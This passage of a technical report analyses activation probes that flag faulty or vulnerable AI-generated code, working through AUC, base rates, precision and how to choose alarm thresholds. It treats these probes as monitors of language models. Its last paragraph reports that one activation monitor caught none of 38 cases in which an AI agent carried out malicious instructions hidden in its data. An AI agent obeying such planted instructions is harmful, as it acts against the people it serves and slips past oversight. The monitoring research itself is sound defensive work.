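If probe scores for faulty and sound code are normally distributed with equal variance, then at a false-alarm rate of 10% the LiveCodeBench figures correspond to hit rates of 57% to 70%, and the BigCodeBench-Instruct figures to 22% to 34%. At the BigCodeBench-Instruct rates, an alarm would miss 66% to 78% of faulty programs while interrupting the developer on 10% of sound ones.

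BigCodeBench is closer to everyday development, since its tasks require several libraries and leave some requirements unstated. When Klassert added worked examples to the instructions, the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.72 for GPT-OSS-20B but fell from 0.68 to 0.64 for Qwen3-Coder.

AUC fell by between 0.04 and 0.13 when a probe was moved to the other benchmark. For each case, the table gives the token position with the best test result out of several, so the figures are slightly inflated. Smaller shifts lowered AUC less. When Klassert held out all the BigCodeBench tasks from one area, such as cryptography or networking, and trained on the rest, the average loss was at most about 0.02.

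Surprisingly, probes trained on BigCodeBench did better on LiveCodeBench, which was not in their training data, than on BigCodeBench itself (last column). This suggests that something about LiveCodeBench makes its failures easy to predict, regardless of how the probe was trained.

Klassert's best F1 score, 0.96 for Nemotron on LiveCodeBench, needs the same caution as the DevEval accuracies. Klassert left out the half of Nemotron's responses that contained no program, and 87.5% of the remaining programs were correct. Because the F1 score treats "correct" as the positive class, labelling every program correct would score 0.93.

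The study of tool calls by Yeats and colleagues usefully reports an operating point. For models with 70 billion parameters, a probe that caught 90% of incorrect calls also flagged about 34% of correct ones. This false-alarm rate is near the top of the range given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and well below the range for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. If the scores for correct and incorrect calls have equal spreads, these rates imply a d′ of about 1.7, and reducing false alarms to 10% would reduce the hit rate to about 66%. A tool call is a short structured request, though, so it may be easier to judge than a function.

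### Hard tasks and faulty code

Di Cicco's probe uses Qwen3-4B's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and predicts with an AUC of 0.881 whether the code will pass. Because no code exists yet, the probe must be using information about the request or about the model's ability to handle it.

Prompt length could explain the probe's accuracy, as longer problem statements tend to describe harder problems. Di Cicco found that length alone gives an AUC of 0.657. To test whether the probe was merely measuring length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained a new probe on the remainders. The new probe had an AUC of 0.842. This is an average over 50 random splits of the data, with the lines refitted on each training set, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one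 split.

The correction removes only the linear effect of length. Short problems can be very hard, so the remaining signal may still mostly reflect difficulty. Di Cicco's problems ranged from easy to hard, but the analysis doesn't control for that. Each attempt was also limited to 1,024 tokens, so some failures may have been long answers that were cut off, which a model could perhaps predict from the prompt.

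A probe can reach a high AUC by detecting only how difficult a problem is. Suppose half the problems in a test set are easy, and the model fails on 10% of its attempts at them, while the other half are hard, and it fails on 90%. A probe gives every attempt at a hard problem the same high score and every attempt at an easy one the same low score, whatever the code. Then 90% of the faulty programs and 10% of the sound ones have the high score. A random faulty program outscores a random sound one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They tie with probability 0.18, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Yet the probe can't separate correct from faulty attempts at the same problem, because it gives them all the same score, so its AUC within any one problem is 0.5.

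Real failure rates can differ that much, as Codex's did on the three HumanEval problems mentioned earlier.

Klassert's results support the same conclusion. On LiveCodeBench, a probe that reads the first token of the response, before the model has written any code, has an AUC of 0.78 to 0.86. Reading the best token position for each model gives 0.85 to 0.90. For Qwen3-Coder, waiting for the complete program raises the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.90, so most of the probe's ability to rank these programs is available before the model writes them. Probes may do so well on LiveCodeBench because its problems are split almost evenly between easy, medium and hard.

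An alarm based on difficulty could still be useful for sending hard requests to a stronger model, or for prompting a team to write more tests before accepting the answer. But if the score depends only on the prompt, the faulty loop in the odd-numbers function gets the same score as a correct one, and the alarm doesn't stop when someone fixes the code. It would also tend to go off on work the developer already knew was hard.

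Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing correct and faulty attempts at the same problem, which would hold difficulty constant. Klassert's data includes ten attempts per problem, so it would allow this comparison. Di Cicco's probe used only one attempt per problem, and adding more would not help because every attempt at a given prompt would have the same score.

### Why ranking pairs is not enough for an alarm

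In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) fitted linear probes to five open models to distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code. The training data were pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, covering four types of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input field. On 152 functions from other projects with the same weakness types, the probes had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 and, at a threshold of 0.5, classified 72% to 77% of functions correctly.

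The harder test used publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. In 147 cases, developers had fixed the vulnerability by changing a single function. The probes scored the vulnerable version higher than the repaired one in 61% to 67% of these cases, depending on the model. This was better than chance for every model, but the uncertainty was considerable. The 61% for the smallest Qwen model has a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 69%.

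A team can't set a threshold from a paired result like this. Both functions in a pair have the same purpose, length and style, so any effect these have on the score cancels out. An alarm compares each function's score with a fixed threshold, so these effects remain. Suppose that introducing a vulnerability always raises a function's score by 0.1, while the scores of sound functions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The paired win rate is then 100%, but the AUC over all functions is Φ(0.1/√2), or about 0.53. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the alarm catches only 12% of vulnerable functions.

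More generally, let δ be the average amount by which a fault raises the score, σ_w the standard deviation of the random variation in each version's score, and σ_c the standard deviation of whatever the two versions have in common. If all the variation is normal,

paired win rate = Φ(δ / (√2 · σ_w))

AUC = Φ(δ / √(2(σ_w² + σ_c²)))

The two are equal only if σ_c is zero, that is, if functions don't differ in their ordinary scores. In that best case, Wiryadi's win rates would give AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67, and hit rates of 19% to 25% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If σ_c is as large as σ_w, the AUCs fall to between 0.58 and 0.62. In a real repository, most sound functions are not repaired versions of vulnerable ones. They may be easier or harder to tell from vulnerable code than these formulas suggest, and only a test on such functions can show which.

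The probe that detects only difficulty has the opposite profile, with an AUC of 0.90 and a paired win rate of 50%. A high score on one measure therefore doesn't imply a high score on the other. Wiryadi calls a calibrated detector with an absolute threshold the main step towards deployment and leaves it to future work. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues note that their score only allows comparisons between candidates and doesn't classify a program as correct or incorrect. These probes could already help to choose among several versions of a function, but the evidence for using them as alarms is much weaker.

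### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Instead of using a probe, a team could use the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens or ask the model how confident it is. In tests by Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, a probe trained and tested on the same benchmark beat both alternatives for every model on HumanEval and BigCodeBench. Average token probability picked the correct program out of four on 21% to 37% of HumanEval tasks and 5% to 6% of BigCodeBench tasks. Stated confidence picked the correct program on 7% to 41% of HumanEval tasks and 24% to 41% of BigCodeBench tasks, depending on the model and on whether the question asked for a confidence level or a true-or-false answer. The concern about reference solutions applies here too, since a preference for text that looks like model output would particularly hurt the token-probability method.

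Klassert compared a probe with methods that adjust a model's output probabilities to match how often its code is correct. The comparison used the Brier skill score, the proportion by which predictions reduce the squared error of always predicting the average success rate. The probe scored 0.59 with 85% accuracy, and the best of the other methods scored 0.47 with 82% accuracy. The comparison covers only Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench. The dataset also includes responses that contain no program, some of which may be easy for a probe to recognize.

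A team that asks a model for a yes-or-no verdict also has no alarm threshold to adjust. When Wiryadi asked the reviewer models whether functions were vulnerable, they gave the same written answer for the vulnerable and repaired versions in 72% to 97% of cases.

The model's probability of answering "yes" is more useful because it gives a graded score. Using this score after letting the model reason step by step, Wiryadi obtained win rates of 45% to 58%, compared with 61% to 67% for the probes. The probes did better on all five models, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. Probes seem to extract more information than simple questions do, but their advantage over careful questioning is small and uncertain.

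### When the model's activations are out of reach

The most widely used coding agents run on closed models, whose hidden states a team can't read. To get around this, Wiryadi proposes running an open-weight model as a reviewer. The reviewer reads the code the closed model wrote, and a probe on the reviewer's hidden states produces the score.

There is some evidence that a model can carry useful signals about code it didn't write. In the BigCodeBench experiments by Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the faulty programs, and the probes read much smaller models. Wiryadi's test functions came from disclosed vulnerabilities rather than from the reviewer models. Klassert did probe the model that generated the text, but collected its hidden states by running the saved text through it again later, which is mechanically close to what a reviewer does.

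A reviewer model has access to the finished code but not to the computation that produced it, so any sign of the writing model's uncertainty is lost unless it shows in the text. Scoring also takes more compute, because the reviewer must process every function from the beginning, along with the developer's request. Wiryadi hasn't yet tested this setup on code from the agents it is meant for.

A team that is already paying for a second model could instead ask a strong one to judge the code. Bui and colleagues had OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini judge the same solutions as their probes. On HumanEval, it was right on 93% to 97% of them, compared with 56% to 69% for probes trained on MBPP. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so its problems may have been included in o4-mini's training data. On held-out tasks from the benchmark used to train the probes, o4-mini's lead shrank or disappeared,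 with an accuracy of 75% to 86% compared with the probes' 73% to 79%. On DevEval, where o4-mini was not given the whole project, it reached 70% to 87%, about the same as the probes. These results favor asking a strong model over probing a weak model's hidden states for isolated functions, but the choice is closer in a large codebase.

Results are mixed on whether a larger reviewer model helps. In Wiryadi's study, the paired win rate was 61% for a 7-billion-parameter model, 66% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 33-billion-parameter model, and these differences were well within the margin of error. In Klassert's study, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model gave the lowest AUC on LiveCodeBench and the highest on BigCodeBench-Instruct. In the tool-call study, probes on the 70-billion-parameter models had a higher average AUC than probes on the two 8-billion-parameter models, but at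 a 90% hit rate their false-alarm rate was clearly lower than that of only one of the two smaller models. Stronger coding models also make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to detect, so a probe's AUC on an older model may not predict its AUC on a newer one.

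## How the base rate of faulty code changes the alarm burden

A team can set a probe with an AUC of 0.90 to catch 57% of faulty code changes while raising an alarm on 5% of sound ones. With the same probe and threshold, most alarms point to real faults when 40% of changes are faulty, but most are false when 2% are.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Let π be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Among N changes, πN are faulty, and H × πN of those raise an alarm. The other (1 − π)N are sound, and F × (1 − π)N of those raise one too. Precision is the number of hits divided by the number of alarms, and N cancels out:

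precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given a fault into the probability of a fault given an alarm. The table shows the results for 1,000 changes, with H at 57% and F at 5%.

| Base rate | Faulty changes | Hits | False alarms | All alarms | Precision | Faulty share of changes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 228 | 30 | 258 | 88% | 23% |
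| 10% | 100 | 57 | 45 | 102 | 56% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 20 | 11 | 49 | 60 | 19% | 0.9% |

False alarms rise only from 30 to 49 because sound changes rise only from 600 to 980. Precision falls mainly because there are fewer faults to find.

A better code generator makes a fixed threshold less precise. Suppose a team switches from a model that gets 10% of changes wrong to one that gets 2% wrong, and keeps the same alarm threshold. Per 1,000 changes, the number of faults that get past the alarm falls from 43 to about 9, and the number of alarms falls from 102 to 60. But four out of five alarms are now false, which may change how seriously reviewers take the real ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the reviewing time per fault found rises from 18 minutes to 53.

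The rule is easier to use in terms of odds, the number of faulty changes for each sound one:

odds that an alarm is right = π/(1 − π) × H/F

H/F is 11.4 here, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 11.4. At a base rate of 10%, an alarm raises the odds from 1:9 to 11.4:9, which is a precision of 56%. At a base rate of 2%, the odds start at 1:49, so keeping the same precision would require an H/F of about 62. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spreads for faulty and correct code, the team would have to raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate was about 0.26%. The hit rate would then be only 16%, or about three of the 20 faults.

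Axelsson (2000) made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two attacks, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million. Even a detector that flagged all 20 records would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be right. Lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, reducing precision from 66% to 58% at the stricter false-alarm rate. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

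The odds formula shows why. A hit rate of 57% can't double, but a false-alarm rate can fall by a factor of ten or a thousand. At a base rate of 2%, catching every fault would raise the example alarm's precision from 19% to 29%. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.5% at the same hit rate would raise precision to 70%, but that would take a better probe, not just a different threshold. Axelsson assumed the attack figures rather than measuring them, and faults in code are far more common than attacks in log records. A code alarm therefore doesn't need a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000. How low the rate has to be depends on how often the code is wrong.

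### How often generated code is faulty

The base rate of faulty code depends on when the alarm checks it. Faults will be more common in code a model has just written than in code that has passed its tests, and they will probably be rarer still in merged code.

Faults are common in newly generated answers to benchmark problems. In Klassert's data, the four open models from 2025 had test failure rates of 12.5% to 43% on LiveCodeBench and 53% to 62% on BigCodeBench-Instruct. These rates cover only responses that contained a program. Nemotron's 12.5% would be 56% if responses without one counted as failures. The rates also depend on the instructions, and every model's failure rate fell by 9 to 12 percentage points when Klassert added worked examples to the BigCodeBench tasks.

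Wiryadi cites an audit by Fu and colleagues, which found security weaknesses in 24% to 29% of Python and JavaScript snippets from AI assistants. They first released the audit in 2023, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

Tests remove many faults but leave some behind. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) brings together several audits of patches, which are code changes meant to fix a reported problem. In one audit, 877 patches from three systems had passed the selected tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects, but 68 (7.8%) failed when the auditors ran all of the developers' available tests. In another audit, *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark and rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

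Tests written by a model are a weaker filter. Among patches that passed such tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed tests that the researchers had withheld.

The best evidence on merged code comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can review and accept. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests by five coding agents, including OpenAI Codex, Devin and GitHub Copilot, for 30 days. For 22.9% of the pull requests, a later fix touched at least one of the same files. When human annotators and a language model checked whether the later change actually corrected the earlier one, the rate fell to 4.5%.

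Reverts, which undo a change completely, are rarer. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) gives revert rates of 1.1% for commits by Claude Code, 1.38% for OpenHands and 0.17% for Aider. A commit is a recorded set of edits, often smaller than a pull request.

The table shows how each base rate would affect the example alarm if its hit rate stayed at 57% and its false-alarm rate at 5%.

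| What researchers counted | Share faulty | Precision of the example alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that failed BigCodeBench-Instruct tests | 53–62% | 93–95% |
| Programs that failed LiveCodeBench tests | 12.5–43% | 62–89% |
| Snippets with a security weakness | 24–29% | 78–82% |
| Patches that passed AI-generated tests but failed withheld ones | 22–33% | 76–85% |
| Patches that passed benchmark tests but failed strengthened ones | 19.8% | 74% |
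| Patches that passed benchmark tests but failed the developers' other tests | 7.8% | 49% |
| Merged agent pull requests with a possible fix within 30 days | 22.9% | 77% |
| Merged agent pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days | 4.5% | 35% |
| Agent commits that the project later reverted | 0.17–1.38% | 2–14% |

The two rows on fixes cover the same pull requests but define a fault differently. Most alarms are correct if a fault means that someone later fixed something in the same file, but most are false if it means that someone later fixed the change itself. In practice, the hit rate and false-alarm rate would also differ, because the second definition would move some changes from the faulty group to the sound one.

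The verified figure is probably the better guide to what a developer would call a true alarm, but it is likely too low because it excludes faults that nobody noticed within 30 days and faults that someone fixed without a pull request. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rate for newer agents could be quite different.

The audit of 877 patches has a similar problem. Besides running the developers' tests, the auditors generated inputs to check whether patches behaved differently from the projects' own fixes, and 260 did. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. For two thirds of the sample, they couldn't tell whether an alarm would have been right.

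How AI-generated code compares with human code depends on the measure. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones in the same repositories (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). However, Claude Code (1.1% against 1.6%) and Aider (0.17% against 0.90%) had lower revert rates than the human developers on the same projects, and only OpenHands had a higher one (1.38% against 1.03%).

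In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines from merged pull requests and tried 88 combinations of measurement choices to see whether developers modified agents' lines sooner than human ones. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found earlier modification when every line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did once the analysis allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. It was also difficult to tell which modifications fixed defects. Keyword rules agreed with human labels at a kappa of only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while language models reached 0.69 to 0.72. A team that estimates its base rate by searching commit messages for words like "fix" should therefore check a sample by hand.

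### Alarms on single lines

Flagging a single line is much more useful than flagging a whole program, because the developer has less to read. But nearly all lines are correct, even in programs that fail, which makes faulty lines much harder to flag accurately.

Klassert trained probes to find the lines that a repair had changed, using programs by Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B. In one dataset, limited to correct programs and those with at most three faulty lines, 1.21% of Qwen3-Coder's lines and 0.27% of GPT-OSS-20B's were faulty. The probes ranked lines moderately well, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76, but their F1 scores were between 0.001 and 0.09.

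F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate) = 2 × hits / (alarms + faulty lines)

An alarm on every line would have a perfect hit rate but an F1 of only 0.02 on the Qwen3-Coder data, because its precision would be 1.21%.

Klassert tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on one of these small-fault setups. The best threshold, 0.8, raised F1 from 0.039 to 0.066. Signal detection theory explains why there was so little to gain. In the next table, we assume an AUC of 0.73, normally distributed scores with equal spreads for faulty and correct lines, and 10,000 lines, of which 121 are faulty.

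| False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 4,940 | 81% | 1.9% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 41 | 988 | 34% | 4.0% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 26 | 494 | 22% | 5.1% | 0.08 |
| 2% | 14 | 198 | 12% | 6.7% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 7% | 8.1% | 0.08 |

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but loses hits almost as fast. No threshold gives an F1 above about 0.09, which is also the best score Klassert measured for Qwen3-Coder on these data. Recalibrating the scores would not help, because rescaling them leaves their ranking unchanged. A probe would need an AUC of about 0.96 on Qwen3-Coder's lines and 0.98 on GPT-OSS-20B's to flag half of the faulty lines and have half of its alarms be correct.

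The results look better when more lines are faulty. In a second dataset, which also included programs with larger faults, 13.5% of Qwen3-Coder's lines were faulty. The best threshold raised one probe's F1 on this dataset from 0.26 to 0.32. An F1 of 0.32 is still a small improvement on flagging every line, which would score about 0.24.

The labels add some uncertainty because the model that repaired the programs sometimes rewrote more than it needed to. In Klassert's manual check of 100 samples, the labels matched the visible fault in nearly 90%. Some alarms counted as false may therefore have been reasonable, and some counted as hits may have flagged harmless lines that the repair happened to change. But errors of this size can't explain a precision of 5%.

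### Checking flagged code a second time

The usual remedy for a low base rate is to run a second check, such as a set of tests, a static analyser or another model, only on the code that the first check flags. The base rate is higher in the flagged code because the first check has already removed most of the sound code.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the probe flags 102, of which 57 are faulty. The base rate is then 56% among the flagged changes, compared with 10% among all changes. Suppose also that a second check catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes.

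| Check | Faults flagged | Sound changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 57 | 45 | 56% |
| Second check alone, on all 1,000 changes | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Probe, then second check on the 102 flagged changes | 46 | 4.5 | 91% |

Neither check is very precise alone, but nine out of ten changes flagged by both are faulty. The second check also runs on 102 changes instead of 1,000, which matters if it is slow or expensive. However, a fault now has to trigger both checks, so 54 of the 100 faults go unreported, compared with 43 for the probe alone.

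A team can recover some of those faults by lowering the first threshold, since the extra false alarms go to a machine rather than a developer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the probe has a hit rate of 83% and sends 263 changes to the second check. That check forwards 67 faults and 18 sound changes to developers, a precision of 79%. The two-stage alarm finds more faults than the probe did alone at the stricter threshold, with fewer than half as many false alarms.

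This arithmetic assumes that the two checks make independent errors. When the probe has flagged a change, the second check must be no more likely than usual to reject it if it is sound, and no less likely to catch it if it is faulty. This assumption is often doubtful, because unusual but correct code might lead both a probe and a second language model to raise false alarms. If the second check wrongly rejects half of the probe's 45 false alarms instead of a tenth, precision falls from 91% to 67%.

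Wu and colleagues note that a generated test may rest on the same misreading of the request as the faulty patch. A model that treats "even positions" as the second, fourth and sixth items could write both the faulty odd-numbers loop and a test that the loop passes. Revising patches in response to the generated tests makes this worse. After revision, the share of passing patches that failed the withheld tests rose from 22% to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 33% to 36% for GPT-4o.

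A test suite can also reject good code. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, filtering patches with generated tests kept only 20% of the correct ones. Used as an alarm, this filter would have a false-alarm rate of 80%, compared with 10% in the example. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines the problem on 619 tasks with 82,579 candidate patches. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration reproduced the original problem and accepted the official fix on 59% of tasks, but also classified every sampled patch correctly on only 9%. This standard is strict, because a single misclassified patch counts as failure on the whole task, but the result suggests that a test that reproduces the problem can still be poor at telling correct patches from incorrect ones.

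Static analysis is less likely to share a language model's errors because it applies fixed rules, but those rules cover only some kinds of fault. Of 100 patches in the *SWE-ABS* audit that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, 47% contained logic errors and 35% were incomplete fixes that missed edge cases. A general-purpose analyser would probably miss many of these, as well as the faulty loop. The best second check is therefore likely to be a test written from the request by a person or model that hasn't seen the code. If the code fails the test, the developer also gets the failing input, which the probe alarm doesn't provide.

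Klassert proposes a different second stage. After one probe flags a program, another ranks its lines by how suspicious they are. On programs already known to be wrong, the top three lines included a faulty one 81% of the time for Qwen3-Coder and 71% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 59% and 38% for three random lines. Random choice does this well partly because many lines in these programs count as faulty, 42% for Qwen3-Coder and 17% for GPT-OSS-20B. The GPT-OSS-20B result is arguably more impressive because it is further above chance.

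Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *CoHalLo*, had a similar idea but probed small models they fine-tuned to recognize faulty code. The top three lines included a faulty one in 61% of cases, and the top ten in 83%. They used a different dataset, so the figures don't show which method is better.

Ranking lines saves reading time, but it doesn't make the first alarm more precise. The second probe highlights three lines even when the program is sound. If the 102 flagged changes were short programs like Klassert's, the highlights would include a real fault in 81% of the 57 faulty ones, or about 46 programs. That is 45% of all the alarms. At a base rate of 2%, the highlights would include a real fault in about 15% of alarms. The 81% applies only once something else, such as a failing test, has shown that the program is faulty.

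### When a lower base rate changes the ROC curve

All these calculations keep the hit rate and false-alarm rate fixed while the base rate changes. That is reasonable as long as the kinds of faulty and sound code stay similar, and Klassert chose the AUC as the main measure partly for this reason.

The line-level results fit this fairly well. The share of faulty lines is 0.27% in the small-fault data for GPT-OSS-20B and 42% in the data from known-faulty programs by Qwen3-Coder, about 150 times as high. Klassert's AUCs for the three kinds of dataset all lie between 0.70 and 0.76, but F1 rises from less than 0.1 to about 0.65.

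When a real base rate falls, though, the mix of faults often changes too, because a better model or a round of testing may remove the obvious faults first. Suppose that half of a team's faults are obvious and half are subtle, and that at a false-alarm rate of 5% the probe catches 90% of the obvious ones and 24% of the subtle ones, for an overall hit rate of 57%. A better model then reduces the faults in 1,000 changes from 100 to 20, of which 2 are obvious and 18 subtle. The probe now catches about 6 of the 20, a hit rate of 31%, and precision falls to 11% rather than the 19% in the first table. If both kinds of fault have normally distributed scores with the same spread as sound code, the AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.77 even though the probe is unchanged.

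This problem especially affects alarms that run after the tests. Most of the probes described so far were trained on test results, so if a team runs tests of similar quality before the alarm, the remaining faults are the kind the probe was trained to score as correct. The probe may still detect some of them if they resemble faults that tests did catch, but its benchmark hit rate can't be used to estimate how many.

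The false-alarm rate can change as well. The probe that detects only difficulty flagged the hard half of the problems, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose a new model fails on 2% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, instead of 10% and 90%. The probe still flags every hard problem, but the model now solves most of them. The hit rate rises to 94%, the false-alarm rate rises to 42%, and precision falls from 90% to 30%. If the hit and false-alarm rates had stayed at 90% and 10%, precision would have been 63%.

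Indirect evidence suggests that detectors do worse when the mix of faults or of code changes. Wiryadi's probes ranked vulnerable functions above their repaired versions more often when the type of weakness had appeared in training than when it had not, although the two sets of vulnerabilities also differed in how many functions each repair changed. Wu and colleagues describe a test in which nine tools for judging patches were applied to 1,988 patches from a repair system that was new to the tools. None of the tools was a probe on a code generator, but both the learned classifiers and the similarity-based rules did worse than they had on earlier patches.

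A lower failure rate doesn't always come with a lower AUC. On LiveCodeBench, Nemotron failed on 12.5% of its programs and Qwen3-Coder on 42%, yet their probes had nearly the same AUC. Klassert trained each probe on its own model's failures, so the result suggests that a better model's faults can be just as detectable by a probe trained on them. It doesn't show that a probe trained on an older model's faults would detect those of its replacement.

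## Choosing a threshold from costs, budgets and review capacity

A team with a reliable ROC curve and a good estimate of the base rate still has to choose a point on the curve. In signal detection theory, the team chooses by weighing the time an alarm takes up against the time it is likely to save. A team can instead fix the false-alarm rate, the number of reviews or the precision. These rules require less knowledge of the time taken and saved, but they behave very differently when the base rate changes.

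### The break-even probability

Suppose that reviewing a flagged change takes C minutes and that catching a fault saves V minutes of later debugging and repair. If the change has probability q of being faulty, the review costs C minutes and saves q × V minutes on average, so it pays for itself when

q > C/V

If a review takes 10 minutes and catching a fault saves 300, the review breaks even when the probability of a fault is 10/300, or 3.3%. The 300 minutes are the saving before subtracting review time, so a hit saves 290 minutes net and a false alarm wastes 10. Flores, Schiff and colleagues prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) that this ratio, C/V, is also the best threshold for a probe's scores if they are accurate probabilities.

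For other scores, the team can use the likelihood ratio. The odds that a change is faulty are the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of its score. The break-even odds are C/(V − C), here 10 to 290. The alarm should therefore sound when

likelihood ratio > (1 − π)/π × C/(V − C)

Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving this rule in 1954. Their original rule is more general and gives separate values to hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. Here a correct silence has a value of zero, and V is the difference in value between catching a fault and missing it.

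The likelihood ratio at a threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve there, so the right-hand side is also the slope at the best threshold. Lowering the threshold saves time overall where the curve is steeper than that and wastes time where it is flatter.

### A worked example

Take a probe with a d′ of 1.81 (an AUC of 0.90), normally distributed scores with equal spreads, and a base rate of 5%. With the costs above, the alarm should sound when the likelihood ratio exceeds 19 × 10/290, or 0.655. For these distributions, the likelihood ratio at threshold z is e^(d′z − d′²/2), so

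z = d′/2 + ln(0.655)/d′ = 0.905 − 0.234 = 0.67

This gives a false-alarm rate of 25% and a hit rate of 87%. Among 1,000 changes, the alarm catches 44 of the 50 faults and goes off on 238 fault-free changes, so its precision is 15.5%. The 282 reviews take 47 hours and save a net 171 hours. Reviewing every change would save a net 83 hours.

Changes that only just trigger the alarm are much less likely to be faulty than the average flagged change. Each has a 3.3% chance of being faulty, so a developer has to review about 30 to find one fault. The rule still flags them because 30 reviews take 300 minutes, exactly the time that would be lost if the fault were missed. A stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would flag 76 changes and save a net 129 hours, which is three quarters of the rule's saving with about a quarter of its reviews.

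The 3.3% threshold doesn't apply directly to the raw score of a probe trained on different data. If 60% of the training examples were failures, as in Di Cicco's data, a change with a 3.3% chance of being faulty in this repository would ideally score about 0.50. A threshold of 0.033 on the raw score would flag 88% of sound changes.

The calculation also assumes that developers examine all 282 changes carefully and find every fault. If they found only half, flagging a faulty change would save an average of 150 minutes instead of 300. The break-even probability would double to 6.7%, and the best threshold would flag 173 changes. The share they find may also depend on the threshold, since people respond less to alarms that are often false.

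False alarms may also do harm beyond the minutes they take, for example by making developers trust the tool less. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, include such harm in their rule for OpenAI's automated code reviewer, a language model that writes comments on code changes. If D is the extra harm from a false alarm, their rule is equivalent to

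q > (C + D)/(V + D)

Setting D at 20 minutes raises the break-even probability from 3.3% to 9.4% and cuts the alarms in the example from 282 to 131. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision because developers bypass noisy tools. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. This rate is only a rough guide to precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a trivial one. A written comment is probably quicker to check than a bare probe score, so C would be higher for a probe alarm.

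### Budgets, capacity and minimum precision

The next table compares the cost rule with three alternatives when the base rate falls from 5% to 1%. All four use the same probe on 1,000 code changes, and each resets the threshold as needed.

| Rule | Alarms at 5% base rate | Faults caught, out of 50 | Precision | Alarms at 1% base rate | Faults caught, out of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
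| Break-even probability of 3.3% | 282 | 44 | 15.5% | 62 | 6 | 9.5% |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 76 | 28 | 37% | 55 | 6 | 10% |
| 50 reviews | 50 | 23 | 46% | 50 | 5 | 11% |
| Precision of at least 50% | 42 | 21 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The cost rule needs the most information: the ROC curve, the base rate, and the ratio of C to V. It sets a higher threshold when faults are rarer, because a given score is then weaker evidence of a fault.

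In the Neyman-Pearson approach, the team sets a maximum false-alarm rate, or false-alarm budget, and catches as many faults as it can without exceeding it. With a single probe, this means using the lowest threshold that stays within the budget. The team can find that threshold from the scores of sound code alone. Because the threshold doesn't change with the base rate, precision falls from 37% to 10% in the table as the base rate falls.

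Staying within the budget doesn't guarantee a useful hit rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set thresholds for a 5% budget on several monitors that use language models' internal activations to detect problems other than coding faults. Two monitors that also used the visible text had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 and detected 64% and 72% of their targets, respectively. Another had an AUC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 cases in which an AI agent carried out malicious instructions hidden in its data. Gao used budgets because the study didn't measure the cost of reviews.

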